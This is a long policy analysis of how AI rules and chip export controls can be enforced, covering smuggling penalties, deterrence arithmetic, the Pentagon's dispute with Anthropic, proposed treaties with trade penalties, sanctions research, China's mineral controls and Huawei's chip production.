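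The criminal figures in BIS's report cover much more than chips, including convictions of people who sent guns to Mexico and aircraft parts to Venezuela. For chip technology alone, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) puts penalties and forfeitures over illegal transfers to China at nearly $420 million in the year to May 2026. Applied Materials and Cadence appear to account for about $392 million of that.

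Neither company was selling AI chips. When AI chips have gone to China, prosecutors have mostly charged individuals and small trading companies. One of these, ALX Solutions, was founded 20 days after BIS began to require licences for the chips it allegedly smuggled. Another, Janford Realtor, was a Florida company with no real role in the chip industry. In a third case, Operation Gatekeeper, prosecutors say a network exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips and relabelled some of them as "adapters".

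### How likely punishment has to be

Suppose a seller makes an illegal sale worth V and gains a share m of that value. If the fine is twice the value of the sale and the chance of punishment is p, the fine deters the seller only when the expected fine exceeds the gain:

p × 2V > m × V, so p > m/2

A fine of twice the sale's value deters a seller that gains half that value only if the chance of punishment exceeds 25%. For a seller that gains a fifth, the threshold is 10%. If the government also confiscates the gain, the chance of punishment p must exceed m/(2 + m), where m is the gain as a share of the sale's value, and the first seller's threshold falls to 20%.

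When punishment comes late, it must be more likely in order to deter a seller. Applied Materials shipped the machines in 2021 and 2022 and settled in 2026. If a company discounts future payments at 10% a year, a fine of twice the sale paid four years later is equivalent to only about 2 ÷ 1.1⁴ ≈ 1.37 times the sale on the day it decides to ship. Deterring a seller that gains half the value of the sale then takes about a 37% chance of punishment. Long delays are normal, because most of these investigations take years to develop, a lawyer told Gerut.

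The gain from a violation can also be much larger than the profit on the illegal sale. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks, reports that Applied Materials feared losing $1 billion a year in business if it waited for a licence. At a profit margin of 30%, one year of that business would earn $300 million, more than the $252 million fine. A fine based on the value of the shipments would then fail to deter even if punishment were certain.

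That example shows a weakness in the formula for fines, but it probably does not describe Applied Materials' thinking. BIS found that the company had "incorrectly concluded" that finishing the machines in South Korea took them outside US export rules. Coastal PVA Technology, a small Californian supplier that paid over $1.5 million in April 2026, told BIS it had not known that its sales to SMIC needed a licence. It had no formal compliance procedures. A company can't weigh a penalty for breaking a rule it doesn't know about. Large fines may still help in such cases by giving other companies a reason to learn the rules.

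Nobody knows how many violations there are, so nobody knows whether the real chance of punishment is close to 25%. The chance surely varies by company. A large manufacturer keeps records for years and has employees who may report it, while a trading company that closes after three orders leaves investigators much less evidence.

### When a fine is worth paying

California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation looks very small beside the revenue of a leading developer. Fortune reported in November 2026, citing a securities filing, that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter. That is about $1 million every eight minutes. Several violations could cost a company more, but it would take a thousand to reach $1 billion.

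The AI Act's maximum fine rises with a company's turnover. Four quarters like that one would bring turnover to $68 billion, and a 3% fine would be about $2 billion, roughly two thousand times the Californian maximum.

Whether a $1 million fine is enough to deter a company depends on what the rule requires. The publishing and reporting required by SB 53 may cost a few hundred thousand dollars in staff time, and a missing document is easy to notice, so even a small fine can make compliance cheaper than a violation. A rule that delays a release can cost far more to follow. Suppose skipping a required safety assessment lets a developer launch a month before its rivals and earn an extra $1 billion in profit. A $1 million fine would not change the decision, even if it were certain. A $2 billion fine would, but only if the chance of punishment were above 50%.

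Competition makes this worse. If a developer expects its rivals to skip the assessment, it may permanently lose customers by complying, which raises C. Each company might decide to break the rules even if it would prefer that all of them complied.

Fisher-Owens, an export-control lawyer who spoke to Kharon, thought the Applied Materials fine was large partly because of a perception that big companies take little notice of small penalties.

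### Companies beyond a government's reach

To collect a fine of any size from a company that refuses to pay, a government needs something it can seize. In September 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, a US facial-recognition company, €30.5 million under EU privacy law. Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the Netherlands or the rest of the EU, and called the decision unenforceable.

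Domestic shell companies present the same problem. A fine of twice the value of the servers in the Super Micro case would be about $5 billion, but a company that exists only to place orders has nothing to pay it with. Its owners can let it collapse and register another.

Fines on sellers can still restrict buyers that no government can reach. Gerut describes three people who allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, using false paperwork to hide that the buyers were in China. One company's compliance checks stopped the order. Sellers make such checks partly because they have a lot to lose.

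Beijing has told Chinese businesses to ignore certain US sanctions, and Fisher-Owens expects this to make Chinese distributors less willing to name their customers. He thinks some will cooperate anyway because they care more about keeping their American or European suppliers.

### Prison and lost markets

One reply to these objections is that governments should punish the people who make the decisions. Shareholders pay a company's fine, often years after the manager responsible has collected a bonus and left, but a manager has to serve a prison sentence personally. US export law allows prison sentences of up to 20 years, and prosecutors in the Super Micro case originally charged three individuals but not the company. SB 53 and the RAISE Act, by contrast, fine only the developer.

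Prison deters people only if they expect to be caught. In messages that Gerut quotes from court records, one alleged server smuggler told another to remove every mention of China and added that nobody could use their conversation as evidence. If the messages are genuine, he knew about the law and thought the risk was small. Prosecutors also have to prove what a suspect knew and arrest the suspect, who may live abroad.

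Losing a market can cost a company more than the maximum fine. A developer with a turnover of $68 billion, a fifth of it from the EU, would lose more revenue in two months without European sales than it would pay under the maximum fine of about $2 billion. Withdrawing the model from the market also takes away the lead that made the violation worthwhile. However, withdrawal would also hurt European businesses that rely on the model, and developers know that the Commission may hesitate to order it for that reason.

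### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

The most prominent recent case of exclusion from public contracts did not involve a breach of any AI law. In July 2025 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense (which the administration now calls the Department of War). The department later demanded the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

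Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to drop them. When the company refused, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it, even on work unrelated to the military. The department also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Such a designation lets the government exclude a supplier that might expose it to spying or sabotage, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

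The direct loss was small. Spread over two years, $200 million is $25 million a quarter, or about 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Losses from other customers could have been much larger. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

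Courts have since ruled differently on the two designations. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She struck down one designation and, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports, blocked the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic. On 25 September, a D.C. Circuit panel upheld the other designation by two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

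The appeals court's majority thought the department had reasonable grounds to fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse military tasks. Lin found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the department was using it, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. Anthropic could still design a future model to refuse such tasks, but the department tests each new model before using it.

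On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would agree. Morse's reason was that the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The remaining designation may affect more than defence work. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor may find that simpler than proving which of its employees used Claude for which project. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain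 about what counts as a risk.

Anthropic did not give in, although the threat was explicit and the punishment followed within hours of the deadline. It said that dropping the two restrictions would erode the purpose its founders created it for, so C was very high. Its revenue kept growing, but Lin's order had suspended the widest measures since March, so nobody knows what the full ban would have done.

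The case also shows that a government can use exclusion to weaken a developer's safety restrictions as easily as to enforce them. The most damaging measure was the ban on contractors doing unrelated business with the developer, and Lin ruled that Hegseth had no legal authority to impose it. A future administration would probably need Congress to authorize such a ban before using it to enforce a safety rule.

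## Trade penalties on countries that do not comply

A government can fine a company only if it has some power over that company. When a developer's home country refuses to adopt an AI rule, other countries can put pressure on its government by restricting trade. No AI treaty provides for such penalties yet. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by Chinese and foreign experts, lists five priorities for international cooperation, such as comparable safety evaluations and joint responses to incidents, but does not include trade penalties. Several other proposals do rely on them.

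### Proposals for a treaty with trade penalties

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that would certify whole countries instead of companies. Belfield's treaty on chip imports, the Secure Chips Agreement, would withhold only the most advanced chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the strictest terms in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. Their agreement would have the United States and China lead the coalition.

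| Proposal | Who judges compliance | What members withhold | What follows continued refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | International AI Organization | Access to their markets for products that involve AI; exports of chips, models and other AI goods | The country stays shut out |
| Belfield | International AI Agency | Large quantities of state-of-the-art chips | No more chips until the country complies |
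| Scher and colleagues | Executive Council of the United States and China, by consensus | AI chips and chipmaking equipment; other advanced chips unless the coalition approves the sale | Sanctions, restrictions on assets and visa bans, then sabotage or military strikes as a last resort |

To earn a certificate under Trager and colleagues' scheme, a country would have to adopt the international standards and show that it could enforce them. The standards might require it to license AI companies, large data centres and any model whose training takes more than 10²⁴ operations. National regulators would inspect the companies, so foreign inspectors would not see leading developers' secrets. The US Federal Aviation Administration similarly checks whether other countries' aviation authorities meet international safety standards, and it can bar a country's airlines if its authorities do not.

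Many countries would fail a strict test because they lack the capacity to meet it. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. Trager and colleagues would therefore let a country ask the international organisation to monitor companies on its behalf.

Trager and colleagues' most useful idea is to make enforcement a condition of certification. A country that kept trading AI goods with uncertified countries would lose its own certificate. Governments usually prefer to leave the burden of punishing a violator to others, but here the penalty would apply by default, and a government would have to act to prevent it. The drawback, which Trager and colleagues acknowledge, is that if one key market left, others could follow.

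Belfield's penalty is much narrower, because state-of-the-art AI chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips and most trade in electronics would continue. The penalty could later cover chips a country already has, if manufacturers added a processor that needs regularly renewed permission to run at full speed. Belfield expects complaints that the agreement divides the world unfairly, particularly from large chip importers with no frontier AI rules, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. He also wrote in 2024 that smuggling was relatively small, but the later estimate that smugglers took more than 100,000 chips into China that year makes this harder to accept.

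Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would ban AI training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Its trade controls on "other advanced chips" would start at the 28-nanometre generation, which manufacturers introduced around 2011, so a country that stayed outside the agreement could have trouble building cars and phones as well as AI. A member that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice, then remove or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment.

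The draft is weakest against its two leading members, the United States and China, which are also the two largest AI powers. An accused country must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days. The Executive Council can then demand more monitoring or call for sanctions, but it decides by consensus, so the United States and China could each block a finding against itself. Any member may still act on its own against a serious violation, with the council reviewing the action afterwards. Enforcement against either of the two would therefore depend on the other being willing to act alone.

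*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is more optimistic. It argues that if political leaders understood that a race to superintelligence endangered all of them, fear of the resulting conflict might be enough to prevent violations. Leaders who believed this would see C in the compliance condition as very low or even negative, since stopping would benefit their own country. But a treaty also has to deal with governments that do not believe it, and penalties matter for them.

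### Climate clubs

A limit on dangerous AI would protect even countries that had not accepted it, so each government has a reason to stay out and let others accept the limit. Climate policy has the same problem. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposed that a group of countries adopt a minimum price for carbon emissions and put a small, uniform tariff on all imports from countries outside the group.

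He tested this in an economic model of fifteen regions, each of which joined only if it would be better off. With no tariff, the only stable groups barely reduced emissions. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent was enough to bring in nearly every region. At $100 a tonne, participation was far from complete even with a 10% tariff, the highest he tried.

Membership also becomes more attractive as the club grows. Take a country that exports $100 billion of goods a year and would have to spend $2 billion a year to meet the club's rules. If its exporters bear the whole cost of a 3% tariff, and club members buy a share s of its exports, staying out costs it

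0.03 × s × $100 billion = $3 billion × s

The penalty exceeds $2 billion only when club members buy more than two-thirds of the country's exports. If they buy a fifth, it is just $600 million, so the country stays out. The first members therefore have to be large markets, or have some other reason to join.

Nordhaus preferred a tariff on all goods to one based on the carbon emitted in making them, because carbon tariffs were complicated and put too little pressure on outsiders. A penalty that covered only AI products would also put too little pressure on a country that exports few of them, but denying that country chips could hurt it much more.

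Nordhaus's results for different carbon prices also suggest that stricter rules need larger penalties. Requiring developers to report their training runs is a small burden, like a low carbon price, and a modest penalty might persuade most countries to do it. Scher and colleagues' proposed ban on large training runs would be a far greater burden for a country with leading developers. Nordhaus's model also leaves out retaliation, which is a serious omission when the target is as large as China.

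### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, shows how a treaty can use trade restrictions. Members had to stop importing the main chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also restricted imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Even a country that had not joined could avoid these measures by showing that it met the treaty's limits.

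*International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* (Brack, 1996) describes how South Korea at first expanded its own production of ozone-depleting chemicals but joined the protocol when it saw that it might lose export markets. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

Trade restrictions were only part of the reason countries joined the Montreal Protocol. A fund helped developing countries pay for the change, and the treaty gave them ten extra years to comply. Chemical companies had substitutes to sell, which lowered the cost of complying for everyone. A country that gives up large AI training runs has no obvious substitute for the models it would have built.

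Members also considered banning products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with an ozone-depleting solvent, but decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. Trager and colleagues' import ban would face the same difficulty, because it covers goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries. A customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer used such AI to design a pump. Governments could more easily block AI services that a foreign company sells under its own name.

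### Secondary sanctions

A country that loses access to members' chips may buy them through companies in countries that have not joined. Members can counter this with secondary sanctions on those companies. From 2012 the United States threatened to cut foreign banks off from its financial system if they handled certain payments for Iranian oil. Iran's crude exports fell by more than half in about two years, although a European embargo also contributed.

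A third party weighs its trade with the sanctioned country against the access it might lose to the sanctioning country's markets and banks. In 2018 the French oil company Total abandoned a large Iranian gas project after the United States restored its sanctions, even though EU law forbade European companies to comply with them. Total depended on American banks and investors. Small Chinese refineries with almost no American business kept buying Iranian oil.

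An AI treaty could put similar pressure on chip resellers and cloud companies in countries that did not join. The US rule on rented computing already puts such pressure on foreign data-centre operators.

### Whether trade law allows it

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) generally may not ban each other's goods or treat one member's goods worse than another's. A trade penalty for breaking AI rules would have to fit either the general exceptions or the security exception. The general exceptions allow measures necessary to protect human life or health, as long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily. The security exception lets a government take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, in circumstances such as war or another emergency in international relations.

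Trager and colleagues think that import and export controls on AI would probably qualify for an exception to WTO rules. Under the general exceptions, WTO judges weigh how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it, how severely the measure restricts trade and whether a milder alternative is reasonably available. Preventing a catastrophe is clearly an important aim, but it would be harder to show that refusing all AI products from a country reduces the risk more than, say, testing each model before import.

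Trade bans that depend on certifying countries can be lawful if the process is fair, as a WTO dispute over shrimp showed. The United States banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the way the United States applied the ban, partly because it had negotiated seriously with some countries and not others. The United States then made its requirements more flexible and offered to negotiate with the rest, and in 2001 the Appellate Body accepted the revised version.

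The main question about the security exception is whether a government alone decides when it applies, as the United States argues. In a 2019 case between Ukraine and Russia, however, a WTO panel ruled that judges can check whether a war or emergency exists. It described an emergency in terms of armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis. A danger from models not yet built might not qualify, so the general exceptions look like the safer basis for a treaty about accidents.

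WTO law currently has limited practical force. The Appellate Body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses before a panel can block the ruling by appealing. China filed a complaint against the US chip controls in December 2022, and the controls have continued.

### How often sanctions change policy

In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott, Elliott and Oegg (2007) examined 204 sanctions episodes from the First World War to 2000 and judged 34% of them at least partly successful. They scored each episode from one to four on how far those imposing the sanctions got what they wanted, and from one to four on how much the sanctions contributed. They then multiplied the two scores and counted a result of nine or more as a success. Sanctions worked about half the time when their aims were modest, such as the release of a prisoner, and about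 30% of the time when they sought a major change of policy.

Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, rechecked the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition. He concluded that military force had decided 18 of them, the target had never conceded in eight, six were ordinary trade disputes, and three were too unclear to classify. That left five successes in 115 cases, or about 4%.

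Much of the disagreement is over what counts as success. Pape gave sanctions no credit when force better explained the outcome, even if sanctions had weakened the target first. His count is therefore the better guide to what sanctions can achieve alone, while Hufbauer and colleagues' figure is closer to how often they help. Neither gives much reason to think that a trade penalty alone would make a powerful state give up a technology it considers vital.

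Both counts mostly leave out threats that worked. A government that expects sanctions to hurt more than compliance has good reason to give way before they start, so the sanctions that go ahead tend to be against the most determined targets. In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, Drezner (2003) found evidence that threats often succeed before sanctions begin. Researchers later built a larger database of more than 1,400 cases from 1945 to 2005, which includes threats as well as sanctions. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions also worked mainly as a threat, and members did not have to use them much.

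Threats that succeed before any sanctions are imposed may do so partly because the demands are easier to meet. Drezner argued in *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) that rivals concede less than allies because they expect more disputes and fear that conceding now will weaken them in later ones. Threats over AI might therefore work better on a friendly country with a small AI industry than on China.

Trager and colleagues also cite Hoffman and colleagues' *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (2022), a review of studies of many treaties, as evidence that treaties work better when they include trade measures. However, the review's clearest positive result was for treaties about trade and finance. Its finding that enforcement mechanisms might help treaties in other fields is encouraging but much weaker.

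### China's mineral controls

In April 2025, the United States sharply raised tariffs on Chinese goods. China then began to require export licences for seven rare-earth elements and magnets made from them. These elements are used in electric motors, missiles and many other products. Within weeks, some foreign carmakers ran short of magnets, and Ford stopped production at a Chicago plant for a week.

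The two governments soon began bargaining with their controls. In May the United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China, then lifted the restriction in July after China agreed to speed up its mineral licences. In October China added five more elements to its controls and extended its rules to products that foreign factories make with Chinese rare earths. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) compares this extension with the reach of US semiconductor controls. Later in October, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a truce. China suspended the October rules for a year, and the United States cut some tariffs and suspended its rule on subsidiaries of companies on the Entity List.

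China extended the truce on 9 November 2026 by suspending the October rules for another two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) reports that the suspension also covers industrial diamonds and lithium-battery technology, and that the two countries are still negotiating a broader trade deal. The April 2025 licences remain in force, so exporters still need case-by-case approval for elements such as dysprosium and terbium, which high-performance magnets require.

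A separate suspension covers gallium, germanium and antimony. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that China's ban on selling these metals to the United States will stay suspended until 27 January 2027, although sales to American military users remain illegal. China announced the extension on 24 November, a few days after threatening countermeasures against the new US rule on rented computing. The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) links the extension to a summit between Trump and Xi the previous week.

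These events show that retaliation can win concessions on technology controls, but not that it can remove them. The United States dropped the software restriction and suspended the subsidiaries rule, but it kept its licence requirements for advanced chips, and it introduced the rented-computing rule while China could still have ended the truce. The US government had other reasons to compromise, including the cost of the tariffs to American consumers, so China's mineral restrictions may not fully explain the concessions.

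Retaliation can also affect smaller members of a coalition. In autumn 2025, the Dutch government issued an order giving it control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, several carmakers ran short of basic chips, and in November the Dutch government suspended the order. The Netherlands is also home to ASML, whose lithography machines any coalition would need to control.

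### When both sides can retaliate

The compliance condition assumes that a government will carry out its threat once it detects a violation. When the target controls something the government needs, that is no longer certain. If q is the chance that the government goes ahead, the target complies when

C < p × q × (F + A)

For a state, F is usually close to zero. If compliance costs a country $100 billion, the trade it would lose is worth $300 billion and the chance of detection is 80%, it complies if it thinks q is above about 42%. Better inspections would help only a little, because q would still have to exceed a third even if detection were certain.

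The country can estimate q from the sender's costs. Suppose the sender values the penalty at $100 billion but would lose $20 billion in exports and expects $150 billion of damage from retaliation. Carrying out the threat would leave it $70 billion worse off, so the threat looks like a bluff. If stockpiles and other suppliers reduced the damage to $50 billion, the sender would gain $30 billion, and the same threat would be believable.

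China currently has the advantage in a short confrontation, because a carmaker without magnets may have to stop production within weeks, whereas a developer that cannot buy new chips can keep using its old ones and falls behind gradually. Withholding minerals also costs China little revenue. Its exports of rare earths, not counting magnets, earned only about half a billion dollars in 2024, while Nvidia sold $17 billion of products to China in its financial year to January 2025.

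Stockpiles would help the United States and its allies, because minerals keep for years and the quantities needed are small. Developing new suppliers takes longer. In July 2025, the US Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, an American rare-earth producer, and guaranteed a minimum price for some of its output so that cheap Chinese supplies could not drive it out of business. The company's large new magnet factory was not due to start production until 2028. Japan has been reducing its dependence on China since China restricted rare-earth exports to it in 2010, but a decade later it still bought more than half of its rare earths from China.

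The design of a treaty can also raise q. Automatic enforcement, as in Trager and colleagues' scheme, makes it harder for one government to back down quietly when retaliation begins. A coalition could promise to share minerals with any member that China singled out. It could also start with a small penalty that it can sustain, since a threat to end all trade over a missed inspection is hard to believe. The target must also believe that compliance will end the penalty. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for relief from sanctions, but the United States withdrew from the deal three years later.

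Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could agree to install switches in their large chip clusters that would let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters. Neither would then have to wait for a trade penalty to take effect. The other side could still retaliate with its own switch, but both would know in advance what they might lose through a violation. China would have to install the switches in clusters of its own chips as well as American ones.

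## Countries that make their own AI chips

China is the main country trying to make AI chips without American or allied suppliers. Its leading designer is Huawei, a telecoms and electronics company that sells its AI chips under the name Ascend. The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019. The more chips China can make and the better they are, the more they reduce A, the value of the access China could lose.

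### The steps in making an AI chip

A company first designs the chip using specialised software. Huawei has the engineers for this, but it cannot freely buy American design tools because it is on the US Entity List. A foundry then makes the chip using lithography, which prints patterns on silicon wafers with light. The most advanced foundries use extreme-ultraviolet light, whose short wavelength prints the finest patterns. ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, and the Dutch government has not let it ship any to China.

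SMIC, the foundry that makes most of Huawei's newer chips, uses older deep-ultraviolet machines and prints the finest layers in several exposures. Each extra exposure takes time and can introduce errors. According to Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI development, SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC fits about twice as many with the process it uses for Nvidia's newest chips, and Epoch expects a gap of that size to last until at least 2030.

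Some chips on every wafer have defects, and the share that work is called the yield. If defects fall at random, with an average of d per square millimetre, the yield for a chip with an area of a square millimetres is

yield = e^(−d × a)

Manufacturing defects ruin a larger share of large chips than of small ones. In Epoch's example, 70% of phone processors measuring 137 square millimetres work, but at the same defect rate only about 12% of chips measuring 800 square millimetres would. An Ascend chip contains two processor dies, or pieces of silicon, and between 2025 and 2026 Huawei shrank each one from about 665 square millimetres to about 400. At the defect rate in Epoch's example, that would raise the share of working dies from about 18% to 35%, but the smaller dies have less room for the circuits that do the calculations.

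The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep it busy. The United States restricted sales of this memory to China in December 2024. Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million stacks by then, which Epoch expects them to use up in 2026. China's own suppliers, CXMT and the smaller XMC, have only begun to mass-produce it.

Memory is now the tightest limit on Huawei's output. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them, far more than China could supply with memory.

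A packaging plant joins the processor to the memory. Chinese companies have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades and can still import much of the equipment. Huawei plans to use this strength to make up for its coarser printing, by stacking one layer of processor circuits on top of another. It calls the technique LogicFolding and first used it in a phone chip in 2026. Huawei says the chip has 54% more transistors in the same area and uses 41% less power. The first Ascend chip with LogicFolding is due in 2030. Large AI chips are harder to stack because they run hot and both layers have to work. At the defect rate in Epoch's example, fewer than 2% of two-layer stacks measuring 800 square millimetres would work.

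Finally, developers need a network to connect thousands of chips and software to keep them all busy. Networking is one of Huawei's strengths, but CANN, its software for programming Ascend chips, is much less mature than Nvidia's equivalent, CUDA. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Ascend, reports that the Ascend version of a widely used program for running models has only some of the Nvidia version's features. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026), a model that handles images and text, was trained entirely on Ascend, but its developers had to rebuild a core routine that existed only for GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia makes. Export controls do little to stop this kind of work, which mostly takes time and good engineers.

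### Controls on chipmaking equipment

Export controls on finished chips matter less as the buying country's own factories improve, and controls on chipmaking machines slow that improvement. The United States restricted both in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands added their own equipment controls in 2023.

The machines that make advanced chips are much harder to copy than the chips themselves. An extreme-ultraviolet machine produces light by firing a laser at tens of thousands of tin droplets a second, then focuses it with some of the smoothest mirrors ever made. ASML and its suppliers took about two decades to make the technology reliable enough for factories. Epoch expects China's own version to arrive after 2030.

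Extreme-ultraviolet chipmaking machines are also harder to smuggle than servers. Each weighs well over 100 tonnes and needs engineers from its manufacturer, ASML, to install and maintain it. ASML sells only a few dozen a year and knows where each one is.

Equipment controls come too late for machines already delivered. An AI chip is out of date within a few years, but a lithography machine can work for decades with spare parts and repairs. Chinese factories bought so many older types of lithography machine that China was ASML's largest market in 2024, and SMIC can use such machines to make Ascend chips.

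The controls also have gaps, particularly for stacking. Epoch notes that US rules restrict the American company Lam Research's machines for etching connections through silicon, but China can still buy Tokyo Electron's. The machines that bond chips together are uncontrolled. Besi, a Dutch company that leads the market for one type of bonding machine, made about 27% of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the last quarter. To close this gap, at least the Netherlands and Austria, where the main suppliers are, would have to cooperate soon, because the Chinese toolmaker Naura unveiled its own bonding machine in March 2026.

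### Output and performance

Huawei publishes its product plans but few production figures, so Epoch AI estimates its output from the supply of memory. The estimate is about the same as the total Huawei reportedly expects to ship. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) gives market-share forecasts by the brokerage Bernstein, and Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (2026) gives others by the research firm TrendForce. Companies' own claims need more caution. They include Huawei's revenue forecast, in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026), and its plans for clusters, which Converge Digest lists. Biren, a smaller chipmaker, made its claim to the state newspaper Global Times, which published it in Chu's *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (2026).

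| Measure, for 2026 | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Chips produced | Huawei 1.5 million, Nvidia 5.9 million | Outside analysts (Epoch AI) |
| Computing power of those chips | Huawei 880,000 H100s' worth, Nvidia 23 million | Outside analysts (Epoch AI) |
| Share of China's AI chip market | Huawei about 50%, Nvidia about 8% | Outside analysts (Bernstein, in ABC News) |
| Share of China's AI server market | Chinese designs 79%, foreign designs 21% | Outside analysts (TrendForce, in Deng) |
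| Huawei's revenue from AI chips | About $12 billion, up from $7.5 billion | Huawei (in Tom's Hardware) |
| Largest cluster planned for the year | More than 520,000 Ascend 950DT chips | Huawei (in Converge Digest) |
| Performance of Biren's next chip | Level with Nvidia's H200 | Biren, through Chinese state media (in Chu) |

The Ascend 950, Huawei's flagship chip for 2026, performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 8,000. That is half the TPP of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, and less than a sixth of the 54,000 for Nvidia's current B300. Huawei is closer to Nvidia in memory bandwidth. The 950DT, the version with faster memory, can move 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with 4,800 for the H200 and 8,000 for the B300. The difference between these two gaps probably explains why analysts told ABC News that the 950 series was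 roughly comparable to the H200 by some measures, while Epoch puts Huawei about four years behind.

Huawei can make relatively few 950DTs, the better version. Epoch estimates that they will account for only 320,000 of the 1.5 million chips, with 240,000 using Chinese high-bandwidth memory and the rest using smuggled memory. Another 750,000 have slower memory, which makes them suitable for processing a user's prompt but much less so for generating the answer. The remaining 430,000 are older 910Cs with foreign memory that was either stockpiled or smuggled.

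China was considerably less self-sufficient in AI chips in 2025 than Huawei's sales suggest, because those chips contained foreign parts. Engineers who took apart a Huawei 910C found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. According to Epoch, Huawei obtained about $500 million of TSMC wafers in 2024 through another company, Sophgo, which has denied doing business with Huawei.

Epoch estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output of computing power would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Supply should then improve. In an optimistic scenario, China devotes 18 times as many wafers to this memory at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026, and Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

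Huawei tries to compensate by connecting more chips. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD links 8,192 of them into a single machine, whereas Nvidia's standard rack links 72. In calculations with 4-bit numbers, the SuperPoD's peak speed equals that of about 1,200 B300s, or 17 Nvidia racks. Every chip in an Nvidia rack can communicate with every other at full speed, but distant chips in the SuperPoD share connections that can become congested. Huawei has not published measurements showing how much this slows the machine down.

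The planned cluster of 520,000 950DTs looks premature, because it would need more of these chips than Huawei is likely to make in all of 2026. Huawei's existing data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is much smaller, with a capacity of about 81,000 H100s according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts this at 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

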